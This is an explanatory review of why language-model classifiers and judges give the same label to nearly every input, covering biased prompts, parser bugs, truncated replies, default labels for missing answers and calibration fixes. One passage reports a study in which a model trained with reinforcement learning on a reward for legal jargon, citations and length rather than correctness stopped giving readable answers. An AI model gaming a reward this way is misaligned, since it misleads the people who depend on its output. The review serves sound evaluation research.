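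The seventh model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged fewer transactions, partly because some prompts exceeded its length limit and the scoring software counted missing answers as "benign". Worked examples made most of the models' answers less uniform, but no better at identifying which transactions to flag. On the larger set, recall fell to between 79% and 98% for the six other models, while precision stayed within a percentage point of the base rate.

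The labels are predictable to some extent. A pair of conventional machine-learning models caught 56.8% of the illicit transactions in the larger set, and 84.8% of their flags were correct. But those models received ready-made counts of suspicious patterns, whereas the language models' prompts never identified the transaction to judge. The prompts had an unfilled placeholder instead of its identifier, and 324 of the 3,753 left the transaction out altogether. A model given a suspicious-looking network, but not told which transfer is in question, has little basis for anything but the same answer every time.

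Nitarach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the errors to the models' reasoning alone. Missing transactions don't fully explain the errors, because with worked examples the models still flagged 61% to 97% of the benign transactions that did appear in the larger set's prompts. But those transactions were still unmarked. The team has released corrected prompts but has not yet run a language model on them. Until someone does, the result shows that recent models can give a nearly constant answer, but not that they cannot do this task.

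The same experiment shows that a constant answer can look useful. The conventional models had an F1 of 68.1% on the larger set. When a language model rechecked some of the transactions they had cleared, the combined system had an F1 of 87.3%. Nitarach and colleagues then replaced the language model with a rule that always answered "illicit", and the F1 was again 87.3%. They had used the correct labels to select the transactions for rechecking, and most of those transactions were illicit.

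### Truthful or deceptive?

Models that judge whether a writer is lying usually fall back on "truthful", but a change of prompt can reverse this. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested four models on seven collections of English and German texts. With a simple prompt, which told them that the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, the models called most texts truthful. This tendency was especially consistent on the team's own collections, in which people argued for claims they did or didn't believe.

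When Velutharambath and colleagues then asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, the smaller models shifted toward answering "deceptive". With one such prompt, a model reached an F1 of 0.73 on the belief-based texts, where the best scores were otherwise between 0.53 and 0.57, but largely because it labelled every text deceptive. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, tended to answer "truthful" with every type of prompt they were given.

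Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, measured how much instructions alone can change the share of statements that models label truthful. They collected 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged each statement under seven theories of deception, for a total of 39,200 judgments. Every prompt summarised the theory's core principles, and half also included passages from its main publications. The passages made little difference to the average share of "truthful" verdicts, which was 57.0% with them and 59.7% without.

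The choice of theory made a large difference. The balanced accuracies in this table are calculated from the recalls that Markowitz and Levine report.

| Theory | Central idea | Judged truthful (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and listeners believe them by default | 88.1 | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars break conversational norms, often by leaving things out | 68.2 | 52.7 | 49.3 |
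| Interpersonal deception theory | Lying is an exchange in which both sides adapt | 58.9 | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control give liars away | 58.3 | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Leakage approach | Liars' hidden emotions show in their behaviour | 55.7 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and less tidy | 46.9 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
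| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that others could check | 32.2 | 55.2 | 58.9 |

Of the 700 statements, 416 (59.4%) were truthful. The models said "truthful" in nearly the same share of all their judgments, 58.3%, but were right only 54.6% of the time. A program that always answered "truthful" would have been right 59.4% of the time, more often than the models were under any of the theories. The models' accuracy under truth-default theory is the second highest in the table mainly because the theory pushed them toward the more common label, and their balanced accuracy under it is close to that of guessing.

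The verdicts came closest to constant on the hotel reviews, half of which were fake. When prompted with truth-default theory and no extra passages, the models called 98.1% of the reviews truthful and identified only 3.5% of the fakes. When prompted with the details-and-complications theory, also without passages, they called 50.4% of the reviews truthful and correctly labelled 71.0% of the genuine ones and 70.2% of the fakes. The models could therefore tell many genuine reviews from fakes, although their verdicts under the first prompt barely showed it, so a nearly constant answer under one prompt is weak evidence about what a model could do under another.

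The favoured label also changed with the material. When the prompt summarised interpersonal deception theory, the models called 91.6% of the hotel reviews truthful. With the same prompt, they called only 26.1% of the statements in one set of cheating interviews truthful, although 84% of the students interviewed were telling the truth. These percentages pool four models, so individual models may have been more or less extreme.

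### Which model wrote this text?

Language models asked which model wrote a text mostly named one from two famous families, GPT and Claude. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models each wrote 100 short texts of about 100 words and 100 long ones of about 500. Every model then read all 2,000 texts and picked the author of each from a list of the ten. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts. Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

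The models' guesses collapsed onto a group of labels rather than a single one, and the most common guess differed between models. GPT-4.1 was named disproportionately often overall, but Grok 4 guessed Claude most often. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text did not change the main results.

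Bai and colleagues also asked each model a simpler question, whether it had written a given text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. No model did better than that. The average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. DeepSeek V3, Qwen3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered "no" almost every time. Given that base rate, many "no" answers are reasonable, but these models also failed to recognise nearly all of their own texts.

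Other models made the opposite error and answered "yes" too often. GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half of the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for most of the long ones. The lowest accuracy on long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would score by always answering "yes". All ten models received the same texts and question, so the difference in fallback label here came from the models themselves.

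### Do models prefer "yes" or "no"?

On the POPE test, early image-reading models had a strong tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether an object was in a picture. Pham and Schott (2024) extended that test in *H-POPE* and found that the tendency disappeared when the questions became more detailed. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, whether an object was in a photograph and whether it had a certain colour, material or shape. The questions used equal numbers of true and false objects and attributes, with the false ones chosen by four methods. The ranges below cover all four methods.

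| Model | "Yes" to objects (%) | "Yes" to attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 92–93 | 38–45 |
| LLaVA | 58–68 | 41–51 |
| InstructBLIP | 55–66 | 34–39 |

On questions about objects, mPLUG-Owl almost always answered "yes" and was right 54% to 56% of the time. On questions about attributes, it leaned toward "no" and was right 57% to 66% of the time. A preference for "yes" on one kind of question therefore doesn't necessarily extend to another, even when the pictures are the same. Some of the "no" answers may have been reasonable. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, the model says that a fence is not made of iron because it is made of metal, which is an error according to the answer key.

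For text, the best-known evidence suggests that models fall back on "no", although this evidence is less clear than it first appears. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five language models for the same tendency with questions about legal texts, 3,394 of them in English. A neutral wording offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings turned the first option into a statement and asked whether it was true, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed.

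Braun compared how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option under the neutral wording. All five models answered "no" more often when asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you agree that this clause is valid?". Four of the five also did so when asked "Do you disagree?", even though "no" then implied agreement. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The table gives the results for English as percentages of all questions.

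| Model | Second option, neutral wording | "No" to "Is it…?" | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 41 | 74 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 47 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 43 | 102 |

The last column suggests instead that four of the five models share the human tendency to agree, rather than favouring "no". A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two percentages of "no" answers should add up to 100. A model that favoured "no" would exceed 100, but only GPT-4o does, and barely. The other four fall well short, so they said "yes" to both questions more often than they said "no" to both.

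Braun's comparison gives a different result because "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option, while the neutral figure counts choices of the second. With every English wording, however, every model rejected the first option more often than it did under the neutral wording. The models may reject a statement more readily than they pick against a named option, or the neutral wording may have led them to favor whichever option came first. Braun tried only one phrasing of each kind, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

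None of the English results is constant, but one German result comes close. Llama 3.1 8B chose the second option for 41% of the 755 German questions under the neutral wording, but answered "no" to 95% of them in yes/no form. The five models showed no consistent pattern in either German or Polish.

### Twenty-five judges, none of them constant

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that language-model judges do not normally collapse to a single label. It tested whether 25 judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass that test, so the study also checked how each judge's answers were spread over the labels. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and included recent models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

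Each judge did four tasks: deciding whether statements were factually correct (250 items), rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 (250), choosing the more relevant of two passages (250) and choosing the better of two chatbot answers (130). Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the test that, like RewardBench, always put the correct passage or answer first. The new version shows every pair in both orders, so A is correct exactly half the time.

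This table shows the entropy of the answers, in bits.

| Task | Lowest of 25 judges | Median | Even split over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 1.031 | 1.751 | 2.322 |
| Relevance | 0.981 | 1.052 | 1.000 |
| Preference | 0.881 | 1.018 | 1.000 |

A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 0 bits. Magistral Small had the lowest score on any two-way task, 0.881 bits on the preference task, which corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30. It clearly favored one label but was far from always choosing it. On coherence, every judge used at least four of the five ratings.

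Most of the judges also did better than random guessing. All 25 reached at least 70% on relevance, 24 reached 65% on preference and 21 reached 75% on factual correctness, where a constant answer would earn 50% on each. On coherence, the judges' ratings varied but were not much more accurate than a constant. The best judge matched the human rating 45.2% of the time, and rating every summary 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time.

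The entropy check can miss single-label bias because it counts refusals and unreadable replies as outcomes alongside the real labels. On the preference task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose A only 4.5% of the time, and the software could not read 43% of its replies. At least nine in ten of the readable verdicts were therefore B, but the unreadable replies kept the entropy high. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the unreadable replies, not to a preference for B, which would be right if most of those replies were A. The run also stopped after 44 of 260 comparisons, when the API budget ran out, so it is weak evidence about the model in general.

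JudgeSense covers only English and includes no OpenAI models. Still, the choice of models doesn't easily explain the contrast with the money-laundering test, since both include recent Qwen models. The tasks differ much more. A JudgeSense prompt contains the statement, summary or pair of texts to be judged, and most judges did well on three of the four tasks. The money-laundering prompts didn't identify the transaction, and on authorship and deception the models were generally close to guessing. One plausible explanation is that a model falls back on a favourite label when it can extract little from the input. The hotel reviews are a counterexample, because the models could extract the information there but a different set of instructions hid it.

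Adding up the published cases would not give a reliable frequency. Researchers are more likely to report a constant answer than an unremarkable spread of verdicts, and a company that never checks its judge may have a constant one without knowing it. A meaningful rate would also have to be specific to a combination of model, task and prompt. The four models in Markowitz and Levine's study gave the same verdict on nearly every hotel review under one theory, but classified the same reviews fairly well under another.

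## Is the model at fault, or the software that reads its answer?

Identical verdicts may come from a model whose answers varied, because software processes each reply before recording a verdict. The software may cut the reply off at a length limit. It then searches the text for a label, or compares the probabilities of a few tokens, and fills in a default when it finds no answer. An error at any of these steps can produce the same confusion table as a model that gives the same answer to every input.

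### One label inside another

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil tested how often small models abandon a correct trivia answer when a user objects. Another model graded each exchange as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED (the tested model dropped its answer without giving another) or UNCLEAR. The first graded pilot run produced 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear. The parser, the program that extracts the verdict from the grader's text, had recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT because it looked for CORRECT first and INCORRECT contains that word. The RETRACTED verdicts were unaffected because RETRACTED doesn't contain it.

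The results revealed the bug because they implied that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had answered every trivia question correctly at the first attempt. In a later screening it scored 46.6%. Aamir and Bin Adil had also read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so the true count of INCORRECT could not be zero. They changed the parser to look for INCORRECT first and to match whole words only. They had saved the transcripts, so they could repeat the grading, which takes minutes, without repeating the generation, which takes hours.

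SAFE and UNSAFE have the same problem, because a search for SAFE also matches UNSAFE. The parser in *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of safety judges, looks for UNSAFE first and falls back on looser methods if it finds neither word. It extracted a verdict from all 18,240 judgments. Searching the whole reply for UNSAFE first can still record the wrong label, for example when a judge writes "nothing here is unsafe" and then gives the verdict SAFE. It is safer to ask for the verdict on its own line and read only that line.

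Software that searches a reply for the correct answer, rather than for a grade, can also make errors in one direction. If the answer key says Mars, a simple search would count "it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because it contains the word Mars. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of search underestimated how often two models abandoned correct answers, by about 18 percentage points for one and 24 for the other.

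### A parser that finds nothing

A parser can also be too strict. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, retrained a small model that reads computer security logs and names the type of threat and its severity. The original scoring software looked for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type", so the software discarded all 50 threat verdicts and reported an accuracy of 0%. A more tolerant parser scored the same 50 outputs at 76%.

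The severity verdicts served as a control. Both parsers could read that field, and accuracy was 58% with both, so the model's output had not changed between the two measurements. The 76% accuracy combines 100% in ten threat categories with 0% in the other three, which had four cases each. Garware and Zisad attribute this split to the similarity of those three kinds of attack. It could also come from an error in how the new parser matches the model's wording to the official category names. Reading the 12 outputs would show which explanation is right.

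How often a parser fails depends heavily on the model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), text patterns failed to extract an answer from 98.7% of EuroLLM 1.7B's replies on an easy science test, but extracted one from every reply by the 9-billion-parameter version. Such differences can change a ranking. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B on the exam benchmark MMLU when text patterns extracted the answers, but Qwen scored higher when people read them.

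### Comparing the wrong tokens

Some evaluators skip the text and compare the model's logits for "yes" and "no" as the next token. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This comparison is difficult because a model's vocabulary has several entries for the same word. "yes", "Yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are different tokens, each with its own ID.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, audited this step on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture. They ran the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 questions, and every answer began with a space followed by a capital letter. One readout in use compares the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" without the leading space, but the model never generated either token.

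On the 3,000 hardest questions, the model answered "no" 1,644 times. The two-token readout recorded 924 of those answers as "yes", which raised the share of "yes" from 45% to 76%. F1 fell only from 0.82 to 0.76, which understates the damage. Youden's J, calculated from the same counts, fell from 0.66 to 0.40.

The wrong tokens still carried some information. The readout never changed a "yes" to a "no", and it changed "no" to "yes" more often when the object was present (81%) than when it was absent (50%). With other models, the same mistake produced the same answer to every question. This table shows four readouts of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on 500 of the questions.

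| Readout | Share of "yes" (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two token IDs taken from LLaVA-1.5 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Eight token IDs taken from LLaVA-1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Token IDs looked up in the model's own vocabulary | 54.6 | 0.87 |
| Search of the generated text for "yes" or "no" | 54.6 | 0.87 |

The eight IDs cover all the spellings of "yes" and "no" in LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary and work well for that model. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral has a different vocabulary, in which the same IDs do not stand for its yes and no answers. An evaluator who saw only the first or second row would conclude that the model ignores the pictures.

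Searching the text isn't always safer. With another model, InstructBLIP, the text search recorded "yes" for everything, while the logits gave F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.88. The decoded text did not start with the answer, so the search picked up a "yes" or "no" from the wrong place. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend reading the logits and looking up the token IDs for each model. That works for POPE because these models put the answer first, but it would not suit a judge that reasons before giving its verdict.

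Nobody knows how far this problem has affected published results. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report improvements to LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, and none describes how the model's answers were read. Changing the readout alone moved F1 by 6.1 points, which is more than the gains that five of the six papers report on the hardest questions. The audit used a compressed, 4-bit version of the model, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the papers, and it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

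### Replies cut off before the verdict

Judges often explain first and give the verdict last, so a limit on reply length can cut off the verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had two judges compare pairs of chatbot answers and finish with A, B or tie. About 24% of verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were unreadable because the reply had hit the 4,096-token limit. The other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost no failures.

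An explanation of this kind normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the failures to repetition loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage, and suspects they occurred because the study set the judge's reasoning allowance to the minimum. The problem would probably disappear with a normal allowance, so 24% is not a typical failure rate for this model.

Ayyagari then switched to structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed form with one field for the explanation and one for the verdict. Failures fell to about zero. It isn't clear why this worked so well, since a loop inside the explanation field would still reach the limit. In the main experiment, the software stopped the run if more than 1% of the verdicts were unreadable.

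Truncation is harder to recognise when training has changed the length of the replies. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward depended on legal citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes/no legal questions, instructing it to end each reply with a line giving the answer.

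Before training, 90.0% of the replies had a readable answer line, and accuracy was 50.0%. After training, only 10.9% had one, and accuracy was 7.2%. An accuracy of 7.2% on yes/no questions is suspicious because random guessing would give about 50%. Of the roughly 35 replies with a readable answer after training, 65.7% were correct, but this sample is too small to show whether the model's legal ability had changed.

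The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the software may have cut its answers off. Replies were limited to 256 tokens. Their average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and finished at exactly 256. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations without retesting the trained model with a higher limit.

### What the software records when there is no answer

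When the software assigns the same label to every reply that has no readable verdict, the model appears to have given the same verdict each time. The table shows how much the results depend on the rule for handling these replies. It applies four common rules to the 320 replies the legal model gave after training, about 285 of which had no readable answer.

| Rule for a missing answer | Verdicts on record | Accuracy |
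|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 35 answers and 285 errors | 7.2% |
| Leave it out | 35 answers | 65.7% |
| Record it as "no" | At least 89% "no" | Mostly set by the base rate of "no" |
| Pick an answer at random | A mixture of "yes" and "no" | About 52% on average |

Sahoo and Shenk used the first rule. The third would make the model appear to give the same answer almost every time. The random rule, which *ABCD* (2026) uses for multiple-choice tests, would hide the failure almost completely. Accuracy before training would have been about 55% under that rule, so the collapse would appear as a loss of three percentage points.

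Evaluations commonly assign a fixed label when a model gives no answer. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) compared programs that use language models to find security flaws in code, and counted the code as benign when a program returned no verdict, usually because its reasoning had exceeded the token limit. The money-laundering test, in which most models flagged nearly every transaction, also counted missing answers as benign.

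This rule may have affected the results for VulAgent, one of the programs Lbath and Amini tested. They ran it with three language models on equal numbers of flawed and sound functions. VulAgent flagged roughly 66% of the functions as flawed with the model that wrote least (about 34,000 tokens per function), and roughly 23% with the model that wrote most (about 185,000). Both percentages are calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rate. The drop could come from more missing verdicts or from a difference in judgment between the models, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which.

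A default can also be an accident of the code. *eval pope*, a scoring script for POPE hosted on Hugging Face, keeps the first sentence of a reply and looks for the words "no" and "not". If it finds neither, it records "yes". It would record "yes" for a blank reply, and for "There isn't a chair", because it doesn't look for "isn't".

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) records an unreadable judgment as "unknown" and scores it as a safety failure. It reports that counting these cases as passes, or excluding them, would not have changed its results.

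*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a range instead of a single figure for how often a judge changes its verdict. At the low end it leaves the unreadable verdicts out, and at the high end it treats each of them as a change. One judge returned unreadable output in 153 of 735 comparisons, so the high end would be at least 21% even if none of its readable verdicts had changed. (Strictly, the lowest possible rate comes from counting every unreadable verdict as unchanged, which gives a slightly smaller number than leaving them out.)

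Unreadable answers can create a false improvement as well as a false failure. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tests models on compressed language, counts unreadable answers as wrong. In one test, the software could extract only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's answers to the uncompressed version, and compression appeared to raise accuracy by five points. The paper attributes this apparent gain to the extraction failures, and reports gains only where the software could read at least 95% of the answers to the uncompressed version.

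### Cloe: the letter A on 98.6% of an exam

Cloe, a small compressed model, itself gave the same letter for almost every question on an exam, and its score stayed close to guessing when its developers changed how they read its answers. Malik, Devan and Mehra made Cloe from Qwen3.5-0.8B by restricting the weights in most of its layers to three possible values (*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, 2026). When they asked it for a letter on each of MMLU's 14,042 four-option questions, its accuracy was 22.97%. A program that always printed A would score the fraction of questions whose correct option is A, normally about a quarter.

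The letter counts showed what had happened. The table also includes Cloe after further training and the original, uncompressed model.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloe | 13,852 | 113 | 14 | 63 | 22.97 |
| Cloe after further training | 6,801 | 2,505 | 1,248 | 3,488 | 24.31 |
| Original model | 301 | 2,914 | 2,524 | 8,303 | 44.72 |

Further training made the answers much more varied, raising the entropy of the letters from 0.12 to 1.76 bits out of a maximum of 2, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. The original model chose D for 59% of the questions, yet it was far more accurate than either version of Cloe.

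Malik and colleagues suspected that Cloe might know answers that it could not express as letters. They stopped asking for a letter and instead measured how probable the model found the text of each option. For an option with n tokens, a score of this kind is

(1/n) × Σ log p(token | question and the option's earlier tokens),

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by the length keeps long options from losing just because they contain more tokens.

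With this readout, Cloe scored clearly higher than guessing or a constant answer would on ten other tests, averaging 77.1% of the original model's scores. On MMLU it still scored only 27.3%. Malik and colleagues then trained a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the correct letter from the model's internal activations. The probe was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and 26.7% for Cloe, where chance is 25%. This suggests that compression had removed most of the knowledge MMLU measures, although a simple probe could miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

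The new readout was also flawed. The original model scored 44.7% on MMLU with letters but only 27.0% with option texts. Anyone who compared the two models by option text alone would have concluded that compression had not reduced accuracy on this exam.

Cloe still gave the same label for every input within each of three two-label tests. It scored 65.7% on CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), 69.7% on MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?) and 62.7% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). The original model's scores were identical, which suggests that it did the same. Malik and colleagues left these tests out of their average because their criteria required a model to clearly beat both the score from always choosing the most common label and chance-level balanced accuracy.

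### Checking the readout, step by step

An evaluator who finds one label nearly everywhere can check the software before blaming the model. The cheapest checks come first.

1. Read the raw outputs. Take a random sample of replies that carry the dominant label and compare each with the recorded verdict. If the software misread 10% of them, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9^30). For a token readout, print the token that the model actually generated. Jayakumar and Thilak do this for 100 questions whenever they change the model or the prompt.

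2. Count the unreadable outputs separately. Blank replies, replies that hit the length limit and replies without a label need their own column, with no default filled in. If there are many, raise the limit or use structured output and run the test again.

3. Feed the parser hand-written answers. Write several for every label, including lowercase and bold versions, a negated label such as "not correct", and a reply that mentions one label before settling on another. Add a blank reply and one that breaks off halfway. The parser should return the right label for each complete answer and "missing" for the last two.

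4. Compare two readouts on the same cases, such as a text search and the token probabilities, and include a model already known to do the task well. If the readouts disagree, the raw text usually shows which one is wrong. If both give the known model varied and mostly correct verdicts, but give the suspect model the same label every time, the cause is in the prompt or the model.

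## How can a prompt push every answer to the same label?

A model that reads each case can still return one label throughout, because the prompt adds a constant push toward that label. Take the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities, called the log-odds, and write it as a sum:

log [P(safe | x, C) / P(unsafe | x, C)] = e(x) + b.

Here e(x) is the evidence from the case x, and b is a fixed offset that comes from the prompt C and the label words. The verdict is "safe" when e(x) + b is positive. Suppose the evidence ranges from −1.5 for the most dangerous reply to +1.5 for the most harmless one, and the offset is +2. The sums run from 0.5 to 3.5, so the model labels every reply safe, with probabilities between 62% and 97%. Its scores still rank the replies in the correct order, and subtracting 2 from each score restores the correct verdicts.

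A model whose evidence term is zero for every case produces the same confusion table. Its sum is always 2, so subtracting 2 always leaves a tie. No adjustment can fix this model, because its scores contain no information about the cases.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in signal detection theory, which describes a judge by its sensitivity d′ and its criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

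where H is the true positive rate, FA is the false positive rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity corresponds to the evidence and the criterion to the offset. *Represented but misread* (2026) checked whether prompts meant to change a model's response bias leave its sensitivity alone. The criterion shifted in all 14 comparisons and sensitivity in only 3, with an average change in d′ of 0.10. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for chatbots' refusals of unsafe requests. Neither measure works for a constant answerer, since z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, and the 14 comparisons exclude such cases. The evidence for a separate offset is therefore most direct for models that lean toward a label without always giving it.

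### Where the offset comes from

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three sources of bias toward particular labels in GPT-3, a model now many generations old. The prompts in the study contained a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked Positive or Negative, followed by a new case.

- Majority-label bias favours the label that appears most often among the examples.
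- Recency bias favours labels that appear near the end of the prompt.
- Common-token bias favours label words that are frequent in the model's training text.

A model can favor the label of the last example in a prompt, even when most of the examples have a different label. When three Positive reviews preceded one Negative review, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative, although half were positive. Reordering one set of four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. On a task with 14 topics, adding one example to a prompt that had none lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's label. GPT-3 also answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on this task, although both topics were equally common.

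For one of the film-review prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. This is equivalent to subtracting about 0.75 from the log-odds of Positive.

The mix of labels among a judge's examples can also bias its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), this mix added a constant to the judge's score for "Yes". The effect was lopsided because the judge already leaned toward "Yes", and the paper calls this an "inflation-only risk". Balancing the examples may not be enough, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spreading the correct letters evenly over the examples may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

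A developer can also shift the offset by telling the model how common each label is. *Represented but misread* compared this shift with a benchmark for how far a stated base rate should move the log-odds. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the shift was generally too small. Afterwards, it was too large in models from five of six families, and the excess depended on the wording. A remark such as "most replies are safe" could therefore push a judge further toward "safe" than the developer intended.

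The subject matter of the cases can also add an offset. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave the model GPT-J random words in place of tweets and asked it to label them "hate" or "neutral". The model showed no preference with random English words, but with random words from the tweets it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, an offset of about 2.9, even though the two labels were almost equally common in the data. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. It acts like a constant because all the cases share the same vocabulary. A safety judge that reads only conversations about weapons might have the same problem.

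When software scores a label's text without adjusting for length, long labels such as "very positive" tend to score lower than short ones, as long answer options do. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B greatly overused short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" for this reason. Averaging the score over a label's tokens, as Malik and colleagues did with Cloe, removes the penalty but creates a different bias. The model then overused "Business & Finance" because the last word is easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average.

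Fine-tuning can also create offsets. Complicated instructions can instead shrink the evidence by making a model stop using the content of the question.

### Measuring the offset with a blank case

The best-known correction, Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, estimates the offset from a content-free input, assuming that any preference for one label on that input must come from the prompt and the labels.

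1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the case with "N/A" or an empty string.
2. Record the probability of each label. Zhao and colleagues average this over three different blanks.
3. For each real case, divide each label's probability by its probability for the blank, and choose the label with the largest result.

Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.2 for a blank input, and 0.7 and 0.3 for a real case. The uncorrected verdict for the case is "safe". Dividing the case's probabilities by the blank's gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "safe" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "unsafe", so the verdict becomes "unsafe". The probabilities are 0.37 and 0.63 after rescaling to add up to 1. In log-odds, "safe" scores 0.85 for the case and 1.39 for the blank, a difference of −0.54. The verdict changes because "safe" is less probable for the case than for the blank, and the correction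 counts that drop as evidence for "unsafe".

The estimate holds only for the prompt that produced it, so an evaluator must repeat the measurement after changing the wording, the examples or their order. *RBCorr* (2026) describes the same procedure for yes/no questions. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The method depends on the blank input being neutral, and often it isn't. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" biased it toward "positive" on sentiment tasks, and that a single random English word worked better overall.

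Blanks are especially misleading when the task is to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined a test in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the texts are identical, and the model leans toward saying that one follows from the other. That is reasonable for matching texts, but the correction treats it as bias and adjusts for it in every real case. The same problem could arise with a judge that compares a reply with a reference answer. Two blanks match perfectly, so the judge may favour "correct", and dividing by that preference would push real verdicts toward "incorrect".

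### Random words from the cases

Fei and colleagues' alternative, domain-context calibration, uses nonsense texts made from words in the unlabelled cases. The evaluator makes 20 of these texts, each from randomly drawn words and as long as an average case. The evaluator then averages the model's label probabilities across the 20 texts and divides each case's label probabilities by those averages, as before. With the hate-speech figures above, a tweet would need a "hate" probability above 0.95 to receive that label.

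This table gives the average macro F1, in percent, on three sets of tweets with strong domain-label bias.

| Model and number of examples | No correction | "N/A" and similar blanks | Random words from the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, 8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

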